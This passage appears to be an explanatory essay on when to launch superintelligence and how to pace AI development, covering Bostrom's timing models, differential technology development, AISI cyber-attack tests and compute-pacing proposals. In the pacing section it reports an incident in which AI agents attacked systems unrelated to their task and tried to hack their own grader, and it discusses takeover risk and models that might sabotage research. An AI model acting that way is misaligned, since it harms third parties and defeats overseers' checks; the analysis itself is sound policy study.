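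The case for an early launch depends on who counts as worst off. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is bad, but living far beyond that age is not much better than reaching it. The young would then have the strongest claim, because they haven't yet had a full life, and the launch should come significantly later. Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because old people are often ill and lonely, which superintelligence might change.

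He cites as evidence a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year to have excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it also counts against a gamble, because someone who won't give up more than a month of life for excellent health may not be eager to risk all of it.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

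Bostrom's later model drops the earlier assumptions that safety improves at a constant rate and that people could launch superintelligence whenever they chose. It divides the time before launch into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until AGI is ready to deploy. In this phase, researchers make moderate progress on safety, but they can study only weaker systems and don't know exactly what the final one will look like. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between having AGI and deploying it widely.

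Safety work goes fastest at the start of phase 2, because researchers can then probe the real system under controlled conditions and use it to help with their research. Bostrom imagines a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, several years of slower progress, and then an indefinite period in which progress is very slow because only fundamental problems remain.

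A month spent early in phase 2 therefore improves safety more than a month spent before or after it. In many of his scenarios, the best policy, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI sooner than would happen by default and then pause for months or a few years.

This example shows where the benefit comes from. Suppose that a launch today would carry a 20 percent risk, and that the risk falls by 10 percent a year during phase 1. Once AGI exists, it falls at 90 percent a year for three months, then at 50 percent a year for the next twelve months. The last two columns show average remaining life, in years, with Bostrom's death rate and the real one.

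| Plan | Extinction risk at launch | With 2.5% dying a year | With 0.75% dying a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI now, no pause | 20% | 1,120 | 1,120 |
| AGI now, 15-month pause | 5.6% | 1,282 | 1,310 |
| AGI in five years, no pause | 11.8% | 1,094 | 1,194 |
| AGI in five years, 15-month pause | 3.3% | 1,164 | 1,298 |

Reaching AGI quickly and then pausing gives the longest average life at either death rate. At the real death rate, however, arriving five years sooner lengthens the average life by only about 1 percent, while the pause lengthens it much more. The pause also makes it safe to hurry. Without a pause, people would live longer on average at the real death rate if AGI came five years later. For anyone who cares mainly about humanity's survival, the slower plan is better with or without a pause.

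So "swift to harbor" is good advice only if the world can then be "slow to berth". Bostrom thinks a brief slowdown just before superintelligence could vastly improve safety, but doubts that voluntary slowdowns are feasible given commercial and competitive pressure, according to Shortform's *#2525*, a summary of his 2026 conversation with the podcaster Joe Rogan. He nonetheless believes people should keep building AI "even at the risk of annihilation", according to Brapodd's description of his interview with Nicholas Thompson.

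In the paper, Bostrom notes that nobody can simply set the date of superintelligence, and that a badly designed pause could do harm, for example by moving the work into secret military programmes. He therefore says that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy. They could still matter for decisions that are not directly about AI safety. Taxes on data centres and limits on chip exports both slow AI down, so a government considering them for other reasons would want to know whether that side effect is good or bad.

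Conditions during phase 2 could also change the length of the best pause. If systems close to AGI made biological weapons or war more likely, waiting would become more dangerous and the pause should be shorter. A breakthrough against ageing would favour a longer pause. Bostrom gives the example of a 90 percent fall in age-related decline, expected within five years. People might then prefer to launch in 50 years, since about as many people would die during that wait as would die in ten years now.

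### Longer lives without superintelligence

One reply to the whole argument is that people now alive would have less reason to gamble on superintelligence if medicine could extend their lives without it. Critics have complained that Bostrom considers such a breakthrough only as a variation on his main models and never estimates how likely it is. The omission matters most for the young, who could wait several decades for a breakthrough.

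He agrees that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to launch later, but points out that it has been slow. He also hopes that AI short of superintelligence could speed it up, which he takes as another reason for any pause to come late.

Other critics proposed preserving the bodies or brains of people who die during a delay, so that future technology might revive them. He thinks there is a fair chance that existing methods already preserve enough for this, but hardly anyone uses them, and he suspects that the social obstacles are hard to overcome. If the methods became popular, each death during a delay might be reversible, which would make waiting less harmful. Reviving people would presumably require the same superintelligence that might cure the living, so preservation also makes it more important that the launch eventually succeeds.

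### Future generations

The most common objection is that the calculation leaves out everyone who might live later, whose lives were Bostrom's main reason for caution in *Astronomical Waste*. He acknowledges in the 2026 paper that he considers only one side of the question.

In replies to readers, Bostrom said he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated ethics, like one party in a parliament, and that it is worth finding out what each party would want. Several of his earlier papers examined only the impersonal view, and he asked whether critics would condemn those too. He had also planned to analyse the timing of superintelligence from the impersonal view, but says this work may never get done.

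Someone who holds the person-affecting view can care equally about eight billion people and think it is kinder to help them than to ensure that more people come into existence. The view is not selfish, so it was unfair of some critics to reply that a view indifferent to human extinction is sociopathic and should not guide any public decision. But few people hold the person-affecting view in a form that makes extinction no worse than the deaths it involves.

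Bostrom and his critics also disagree about how much governments care about the future. The critics cited plans to store nuclear waste for hundreds of years as evidence that governments do care. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on people now alive, and that public debt may make later generations worse off overall. Both points can be true, since a government can neglect future generations and still care whether they exist.

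Even a small concern for future people changes the result a lot, because average life expectancy changes slowly near the date that maximizes it. In the example with a 20 percent initial risk and Bostrom's high death rate, waiting five years instead of eight months shortens people's expected remaining life by only 2.4 percent and reduces the extinction risk from 18.6 to 11.8 percent. Someone willing to give up 10 percent of expected life for later generations could wait almost 11 years, by which time the risk would be 6.4 percent. A full calculation for the survival of humanity would replace the yearly death rate with the yearly risk of extinction, and would justify much longer waits.

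### What people actually want

People care about more than how long and how pleasantly they will live. They want their children to do well, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom thinks the effects of concern for relatives roughly cancel out, because a grandmother may accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake and they may accept an earlier one for hers.

This reply works for relatives who are already alive, but not for the wish that humanity should continue, which has no counterpart on the other side of the argument. Bostrom answers that such a wish belongs in an analysis from the impersonal view. That is a reasonable way to divide up a philosophical problem, but people now alive have this wish. By leaving it out, the paper calculates what is best for a population that wants only healthy years, rather than what is best for people now alive by their own standards.

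In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the thinkers who have most influenced his views on AI, makes this objection. He imagines asking an average person what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. He thinks most people would find the question crazy rather than answer 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent.

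One could answer that people are confused about what is good for them, but Häggström calls that paternalism. He isn't against all paternalism, but he objects to using it to justify a 95 percent risk that everyone dies in exchange for a chance at very long lives. That figure comes from the most extreme of Bostrom's cases. In the basic model, launching at once with that much risk is best only if safety work reduces the risk by less than about 0.06 percent a year, so that waiting is nearly useless. The objection also applies at lower risks, since most people would probably refuse a risk of 18.6 percent too.

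### Whether the paper excuses recklessness

Häggström also accuses Bostrom of setting himself up for a motte-and-bailey, in which he could advance the bold claim that humanity should hurry and, when challenged, retreat to the modest claim that the paper only calculates what follows from the person-affecting view. Häggström holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this calculation first and leaving the impersonal one for a future that may never come. He fears that policymakers will take the paper literally, and that it will encourage Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, to race ahead.

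Part of this criticism is fair. Bostrom states the paper's limits and repeats them in the conclusion, so careful readers should not mistake it for a complete policy. But he also offers a slogan about moving quickly and says without qualification that surgery is the right comparison, and people will repeat those lines without the assumptions behind them. Häggström, however, describes the paper as arguing mostly for a rush to superintelligence, which leaves out the other half of the slogan, about slowing down. An AI company that cited the paper as a reason to hurry would also have to explain how it planned to pause.

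Häggström's strongest point is about consent. A surgeon needs the patient's permission, however good the odds, and Häggström observes that Bostrom never mentions this requirement. He asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, since requiring everyone to agree would amount to a permanent ban. People could then take account of everything the model leaves out, including their hopes for humanity after their own deaths. But their consent would be very hard to obtain while companies are racing one another, and people polled today would have to judge a risk that experts put anywhere from a few percent to more than 90 percent.

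## The view that some technologies should come before others

Bostrom's timing models concern how soon people should launch superintelligence. More than twenty years earlier, he had asked which technologies people should have first. A world that gets a vaccine before the matching bioweapon is safer than one that gets the bioweapon first, even if both worlds end up with the same technologies in the same year.

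In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom named this approach differential technological development. It means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He proposed it because he thought bans would not be fully effective. If a technology could be very profitable and needs no rare materials or big factories, somebody will probably develop it even if it is banned. Imperfect enforcement may be tolerable for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single violation could be fatal if the banned technology is a machine that can copy itself in the wild. People can still change when a technology is invented, and a few years may be long enough to put a defence in place.

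In biology, he wanted more research into vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and he wanted biological weapons delayed as long as possible. He considered an invention neutral for security if it helps attack and defence equally, unless a responsible country makes it and gains a lead over its potential enemies. That exception is of limited use because every government considers itself responsible.

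In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom restated the idea as a general principle and supported it with the conjecture that, as long as research continues, people will eventually gain every important capability that some possible technology could give them. If that is true, people can't permanently stop one technology while research continues. They can influence only when it arrives and what they already have by then.

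The order in which technologies arrive can matter more than the overall speed of development. Suppose a weapon becomes available in 20 years and the defence against it in 30, and each unprotected year carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe. The risk over the ten-year gap is about 9.5 percent. Doubling the speed of all technology, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result, cuts the gap to five years and the risk to 4.9 percent. Bringing only the defence forward by eight years instead cuts the gap to two years and the risk to 2 percent.

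### Superintelligence before or after the other dangers

Bostrom's boldest use of the principle was to recommend developing superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology, so that humanity would not have to survive both dangers in turn. In the 2002 paper, he expected a superintelligence to speed up nanotechnology research so much that little time would pass between the first dangerous replicators and an adequate defence. He thought nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe, unless the safest route to superintelligence is to copy human brains into computers, in which case it would help a great deal.

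The same reasoning applies to synthetic biology, which includes the engineering of new viruses. Let a be the risk of catastrophe from superintelligence if it comes first, a′ its risk if it comes second, b the risk from the other technology, and k the share of b that a successful superintelligence removes. The chance of surviving both is

(1 − a) × (1 − (1 − k) × b) if superintelligence comes first, and

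(1 − b) × (1 − a′) if it comes second.

The table gives the chance of survival when a is 20 percent and superintelligence removes the other danger completely.

| Risk from the other technology | Superintelligence first | Superintelligence second, still 20% risk | Superintelligence second, 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 76% | 85.5% |
| 20% | 80% | 64% | 72% |

Bostrom's order does better throughout the bottom row. In the top row, it does worse if the extra time halves the danger of superintelligence, because the other technology poses too little danger for protection against it to matter much. If superintelligence removed only half of the other danger, the two orders would tie at 72 percent in the bottom row when waiting halves the risk from superintelligence.

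The argument therefore assumes that both technologies will arrive eventually. It also assumes that a successful superintelligence would protect people from the other technology, and would do so much better than the other technology would protect them from superintelligence. Finally, it assumes that arriving first would not make superintelligence much more dangerous. People who put safety before speed reject this last assumption.

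The argument also assumes that superintelligence arrives in one step, which now looks like its weakest point. AI improves in stages, and a system far short of superintelligence can help someone misuse biology or break into computers. If such AI exposes humanity to a 5 percent biological risk before superintelligence exists, the chance of survival in the top row drops from 80 to 76 percent, and developing superintelligence first no longer has an advantage.

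Keeping technologies in the right order can also take as much force as enforcing a ban. Bostrom imagined a laboratory that invents a general-purpose nanotechnological assembler before anyone has a defence against its misuse. He wanted a coalition of states to restrict the technology until defences were ready, pressure countries that refused, and, as a last resort, attack them pre-emptively.

### Later versions

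For two decades, the idea circulated mostly among people who worried about extinction. In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues tried to make it useful to ordinary research funders and regulators. Their precedent is climate policy, where governments have favoured low-emission technologies over dirtier ones without trying to stop people from using energy.

Sandbrink and colleagues look for three kinds of technology that lower risk. A safety technology, such as better laboratory containment, makes the dangerous technology itself less dangerous. A defensive technology, such as a vaccine, protects people from it. A substitute, such as wind power in place of coal, offers the same benefit with less risk. Funders who want to follow the principle have to foresee what a technology will do and be able to change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude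 that both are sometimes possible.

People can't always tell in advance whether a technology will be safe. Manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons around 1930 as a safe substitute for refrigerants that poisoned people or caught fire. The principle would have favored developing them quickly. Decades later, scientists discovered that chlorofluorocarbons were destroying the ozone layer.

The hope of making aggression impractical is much older than the name. In the book chapter *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg suggests that the Mohists of ancient China were early practitioners. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states, spread knowledge of defensive warfare, and helped cities under attack.

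Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, took up the same hope in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called his version d/acc, short for defensive acceleration, though he also wanted the d to suggest decentralisation and democracy. Buterin disagreed with enthusiasts who would accelerate everything, but he also feared handing dangerous technologies to a few trusted institutions, which might abuse them. He preferred defences that work without anyone in charge, such as cleaner indoor air, secure software and better ways for the public to check what is true.

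In January 2025, Buterin conceded that defensive acceleration might be too slow. He argued that if superintelligence is only a few years away, people cannot rely on building defences in time and must also slow the development of dangerous AI. He suggested legal liability for harm done with AI. If that proved too weak, he favoured a mechanism that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two.

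Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, look instead for an advantage in rapid AI progress. They call AI progress the greatest driver of existential risk, but they observe that it also makes new protective tools possible. They want people to hasten three groups of tools in particular:

- tools for understanding and forecasting, which could help leaders avoid a catastrophic mistake in a fast-moving crisis
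- tools for coordination, such as automated negotiation that helps companies or countries find an alternative to racing and commit to it
- tools aimed at particular risks, such as AI that improves information security or does safety research.

Their proposal is easier to carry out than Bostrom's, because nobody has to hold back a technology that other people want. To turn a general-purpose model into a good forecasting service or a trusted negotiator, somebody has to collect the data, build the product and persuade people to use it. Extra money can bring that work forward. Even a few months could matter. If a dangerous ability appears a year before the tool that counters it, finishing the tool three months early removes a quarter of the unprotected time.

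Many of these tools would also help an aggressor, though. A government could use better forecasts to plan a war, and a company could use predictions of its rivals' moves to try to win the race. Negotiation tools look safer in this respect, since a bargain needs the consent of both sides.

### Clancy's model of faster science

A funder who can't tell which discoveries will be dangerous may have to decide whether to speed up science as a whole. The economist Matt Clancy worked through that decision for the funder Open Philanthropy in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024). He first estimates what science is worth when it brings no new dangers. Counting gains in health and income, he finds that an average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

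Clancy then adds a biological time of perils, which begins when science lets more people engineer deadly viruses. Faster science brings that period forward along with the benefits. He leaves out the dangers of AI because companies drive progress in AI, while universities still do most of the fundamental work in biology.

If the new pandemics can kill people but cannot end civilisation, the benefits of science far outweigh the harm. The perils would have to kill more than about 0.15 percent of the population each year to cancel those benefits, which is more than 12 million of the 8.3 billion people now alive. Clancy takes forecasts from a tournament in which 170 people debated long-run risks. About half were experts in the subject and half were superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting near-term events. Both groups expected far fewer deaths than the break-even figure.

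Extinction changes the answer, because its cost includes everything that would have come afterwards. Let B be the benefit of faster science, r the extinction risk it adds, and V the value of humanity's future, with B and V both measured in years of present-day welfare. Faster science is worthwhile only if

B > r × V

Nobody knows V, and the two groups of forecasters disagree about r. Clancy estimates that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. In one version of the model, using the experts' figure, faster science is a mistake if the future is worth more than about 100 years of present welfare. If r were 140 times lower and nothing else changed, that threshold would be about 14,000 years.

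Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but 14,000 years is still a short future by the standards of *Astronomical Waste*. For somebody who values the future at a billion years of present welfare, faster science would be worthwhile only if the added risk were at least ten million times smaller than the experts' figure, so the disagreement among the forecasters hardly matters.

Clancy's report also considers the order in which technologies arrive. He imagines a grant that speeds up university biology while AI companies are separately close to a technology that would eliminate the threat of bioweapons. Because of the grant, terrorists get a bioweapon before the defence arrives, when the defence might otherwise have come first. A grant that did a lot for health has then also caused a disaster. A funder worried about this can spend its money on something other than speeding up biology, without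 trying to slow biology down.

### Whether protection and danger come apart

The mathematician John von Neumann thought this approach was close to hopeless. In a 1955 article that Clancy quotes, he argued that every field mixes useful techniques with harmful ones, and that nobody can ever "separate the lions from the lambs". He thought military science could be kept secret for perhaps five years, and that any division between useful and harmful subjects would break down within ten. Clancy answers that several years could be very valuable if transformative AI is near. Defenders may need only a temporary lead, not the permanent separation von Neumann was looking for.

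Computer security is the best test so far, because attackers and defenders both now use AI. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published the result of its hardest network-attack test. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. As recently as April, AISI had reported the first success by any model against a small, weakly defended network.

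The new network, Zero Energy, had no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months building and securing it, and that the models ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The test favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). A member of the public couldn't count on doing the same to a well-guarded company, but the rapid improvement since April is hard to dispute.

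OpenAI could hardly have avoided this by declining to build a hacking model. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, which covered an earlier round of tests, reported AISI's view that the ability to attack is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomous work. Customers pay for those skills, and a developer that makes its models better at programming also makes them better at attacking computer systems, so von Neumann looks right at the level of the model.

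The same skills help defenders. In *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a journalist with no coding experience, describes using two free AI models to find a critical flaw in a website plugin with more than 40,000 users. The search took six hours. He reported the flaw so that the plugin's makers could fix it, but a criminal could have done the same search. Professional defenders work on a much larger scale. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that the makers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month.

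After defenders find a flaw, somebody has to write a fix, check that it breaks nothing and get every user to install it, while an attacker needs just one machine that still has the flaw. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports a warning from Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Unlike an attacker, a network's owner has to worry about an AI agent crashing the network.

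Defence nevertheless seemed to be ahead in September, when software makers were issuing patches at record rates and officials had seen no comparable rise in attacks. But Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that by 24 November the NCSC had seen an increase in AI-assisted attacks since September, many of them using software that developers had written to test their own defences. This counts against a policy of simply speeding up defensive tools, because attackers adopted these ones.

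Developers can still influence who gets a capability first. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that OpenAI released a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, only to vetted experts. This head start lasts only until others catch up. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's finding that models anyone can download trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability, down from six to ten. If defenders with early access fix a fifth of the remaining flaws each month, 41 percent are left for attackers to find after four months, compared with 11 percent after ten.

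A head start also helps only people who use it. The NCSC found that the weaknesses the recent attackers exploited were not new. The victims had already had time to fix them, so a few more months of early access to a better model might not have helped.

Safeguards can partly separate the uses of a single model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports a refusal rate of 91.5 percent for forbidden cyber requests in tests of attempts to bypass the rules, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. These measures work only while the company controls access, so they don't apply to a downloaded model.

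Some protective technologies in biology are easier to separate from the dangers. Masks, ventilation and early detection of outbreaks protect people against many diseases and give an attacker very little. Biological software is harder to classify. In October 2026 AISI reported on open models that work with proteins. Developers can remove hazardous material from the data before they train such a model, and AISI found that this could restrict dangerous abilities without damaging the useful ones. But the restriction might not last if somebody downloads the model and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on new data.

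### When hastening one technology hastens another

Some technologies share so much research that speeding up or slowing down one does the same to the other. Bostrom's main example in *Superintelligence* was brain emulation, a detailed working copy of a particular human brain in a computer. Emulated people might share human values and be easier to understand than an artificial mind, which would make them a safer first step. However, according to *Superintelligence 27*, the research might first produce neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying any person. Bostrom thought this was probably bad.

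Developing brain emulation first would also leave a second transition for later, when somebody built a superintelligent AI. That transition might be easier, because emulated people could think fast enough to keep up with the new AI and might be better at controlling it. Bostrom judged that emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition, but he was unsure whether it lowers the combined risk of both.

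Even a small chance that emulation research produces neuromorphic AI instead can make pursuing emulation first the riskier route. Suppose building AI directly carries a 30 percent risk of catastrophe. Developing emulation first carries a 10 percent risk, followed by a 20 percent risk when AI arrives, for a total of 28 percent. If the research produces neuromorphic AI instead, the risk is 50 percent. Pursuing emulation first is then safer only if the chance of ending up with neuromorphic AI is below about 9 percent.

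AI safety research has the same difficulty. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt hope that AI will take over safety research early enough for safety methods to keep up with more powerful systems. But an AI that can design and run safety experiments can probably do the same for research that makes AI more capable.

Some spillover into capabilities research is acceptable as long as safety research gains more. Suppose that, at present speeds, researchers need six years to make superintelligence safe and four years to build it. An AI that doubles the speed of both kinds of research cuts these times to three years and two, so superintelligence still comes first. An AI that triples the speed of safety research and makes capabilities research 50 percent faster cuts them to two years for safety and two years and eight months for superintelligence, which reverses the order. For safety to come first, the factor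 by which safety research speeds up must be more than one and a half times the factor for capabilities research. A company that defends a more capable model as a tool for safety research therefore has to show that the model speeds up safety research enough, relative to capabilities research, to close the existing gap.

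## The view that development should be slowed near the end

Safety research can also catch up if developers slow the growth of AI's capabilities. Advocates of pacing would slow down most when systems are almost powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom describes this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The idea entered national politics in 2026, after the heads of several leading AI companies took it up.

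### An extra year or two

The campaign began among employees. In July, 1,134 people working at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and elsewhere asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to slow automated AI research, as Stan reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026).

Anthropic's chief executive made the fullest case for this view in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its own successors. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the program that graded them. They did little damage,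 but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that was equally misaligned could take over the whole internet.

He thinks a pause made little sense when people first proposed one in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the time. The models of that period could not deceive or plan well enough to be worth studying, and he compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models can, so researchers can now study the failures they are worried about. He believes the risk would fall greatly if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities and researchers spent that time on alignment.

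Amodei's plan has three steps. First, every leading company would give outside evaluators employee-level access. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others followed. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify it. Training would continue throughout. Amodei also feels the harm of delay personally, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

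Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that they agreed with his concerns. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as supporters, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia as a dissenter.

President Trump called the warnings exaggerated and said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said a moratorium would let China overtake the United States. On 8 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already ruled out a pause for the same reason, according to the Center for American Progress. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the companies they could slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, but should stop pretending that they needed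 permission.

On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a safety accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary and covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The White House thus accepted something close to Amodei's request for outside scrutiny but not his request to slow down.

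### Four ways to slow down

Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice. The most detailed attempt to define it comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes four policies that the US government could impose on American companies.

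Under a **pause on capability gains**, the government would forbid companies to improve their best models, including those they use only internally. It could enforce this by making them use all their computing power to serve customers. The rule would need little preparation, and Lifland and colleagues see it as a stopgap until something better is ready.

One proposal would require companies to use a minimum share of their computing power, perhaps 70 percent, to serve customers and perhaps another 25 percent for safety research. That would leave at most 5 percent for making AI more capable. Auditors would need enough access to check where the computing power goes and a way to tell safety research from capabilities research, which is hard because the two overlap. The proposed solution is to make companies publish the results and nearly all the code from the safety share. A company that used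 this share to improve its models would then pay for the whole experiment and give the benefit to its competitors. But if companies have to reveal too much, they will keep their best models and methods out of safety experiments.

A lag rule would let companies use a model to help build new AI only once it is, say, nine months old. Each round of self-improvement would then take at least nine months, however capable the models become. The rule would slow rapid progress considerably but hardly affect slow progress, so people who doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming have little reason to oppose it. It would also give people nine months to catch a model that might sabotage research or pass its own goals on to its successor. For the rule to work, auditors would have to recognise when a model is doing AI research.

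**A ceiling on risk.** Independent assessors estimate the existential risk that each company creates, and the government keeps that risk below a limit, such as 1 percent a month. This rewards anything that makes AI safer, including a less efficient but more transparent design, whereas the other rules reward only slowness. The ceiling requires competent assessors who can resist pressure from the companies, and a government that will not use subjective estimates to punish a company it dislikes.

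The limit of one percent a month is less strict than it sounds. Three companies that each stayed at it for 17 months would create a total risk of about 40 percent, since 0.99 to the power of 51 is 0.60. Lifland and colleagues have roughly that total in mind. In their example, a race at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and a good American policy lowers it to about 40 percent without losing the lead to China. They point out that American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight hours.

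The policies also add time at different stages. A fixed limit on computing power for capabilities research slows progress from the day it starts, so much of the added time comes while systems are still fairly weak. Lifland and colleagues would rather have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and the AI is good enough to help with safety work. A deployment lag comes closer to this. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would ideally combine the two, so that the limit slows progress immediately and the lag makes the slowdown last.

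A limit set as a fixed share of computing power also weakens as companies buy more chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown in which a company uses 64 percent of its computing power for capabilities research. Cutting this to 15 percent would be drastic, but if the company's total computing power doubled every year, capabilities research would have as much computing power as before the cut after about two years.

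In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help develop later ones. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day wait itself and delay a large training run by six weeks. The AI Futures Project estimated what these measures and its own proposal would achieve.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
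|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait, applied throughout | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 15 percent limit on computing power for capabilities research | The intelligence explosion | About a year |

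These are medians from an uncertain model, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the first is slightly too low. Even so, Amodei's suggested waiting period would gain far less than the year or two he hopes for unless regulators made it much longer. The limit on computing power might gain about a year.

Nearly all these policies need reliable records of what each company does with its chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, explains that without such records, a company could obey the rules on the computers that auditors watch and break them on the rest. Even a lag needs these records, although it isn't defined in terms of computing power.

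### Why competitors cut corners

Sacks had a point that companies need no permission to slow down, and OpenAI briefly paused some of its work in 2026. But a company that slows down alone may lose the race.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents a small mathematical model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

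A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, losing the race is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's skill and that the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. It would then get a payoff of about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e) × s for staying behind. Overtaking is worthwhile only if s is greater than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses

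s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1

With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader takes only 30 percent of the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Taking more would tempt the runner-up to rush past. If the runner-up minded losing only half as much, the leader could double its precautions without being overtaken.

If the teams know nobody's skill, not even their own, they all choose the same safety level. With n teams it is μ/(n × e), again with a maximum of 1. Under full enmity, the model gives these chances of disaster:

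| Importance of skill | Two teams, skills unknown | Two teams, skills known | Five teams, skills unknown | Five teams, skills known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (μ = 1) | 50% | 67% | 80% | 83% |
| High (μ = 4) | 0% | 23% | 20% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity between them make disaster more likely, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, so does information about how close the teams are to each other. Teams that know they are close together take less care, and this outweighs the extra care of teams that know they are far ahead.

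Verified reports of computing power show companies how close their rivals are, so publishing them without a speed limit could well make the race worse. But if companies can use the reports to hold one another to a limit, the reports remove the reason for cutting corners. The model does not cover this case, because its teams cannot make binding agreements.

The model is crude because it assumes that the race has a single finish, that nobody learns anything during it, and that a losing team's unsafe system does no harm. Its account of the incentives still applies to all four policies, because companies would give up speed under each one, and a rival not bound by the rules would gain whatever they lose.

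### The lead and the law

The most important rivals not bound by American rules are in China. Lifland and colleagues estimated in August that the United States was four to eight months ahead. If American companies halted, China would take about a year to catch up. That is longer than the present lead because Chinese developers rely partly on American algorithms and on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), and a halt would leave them with no new American work to copy.

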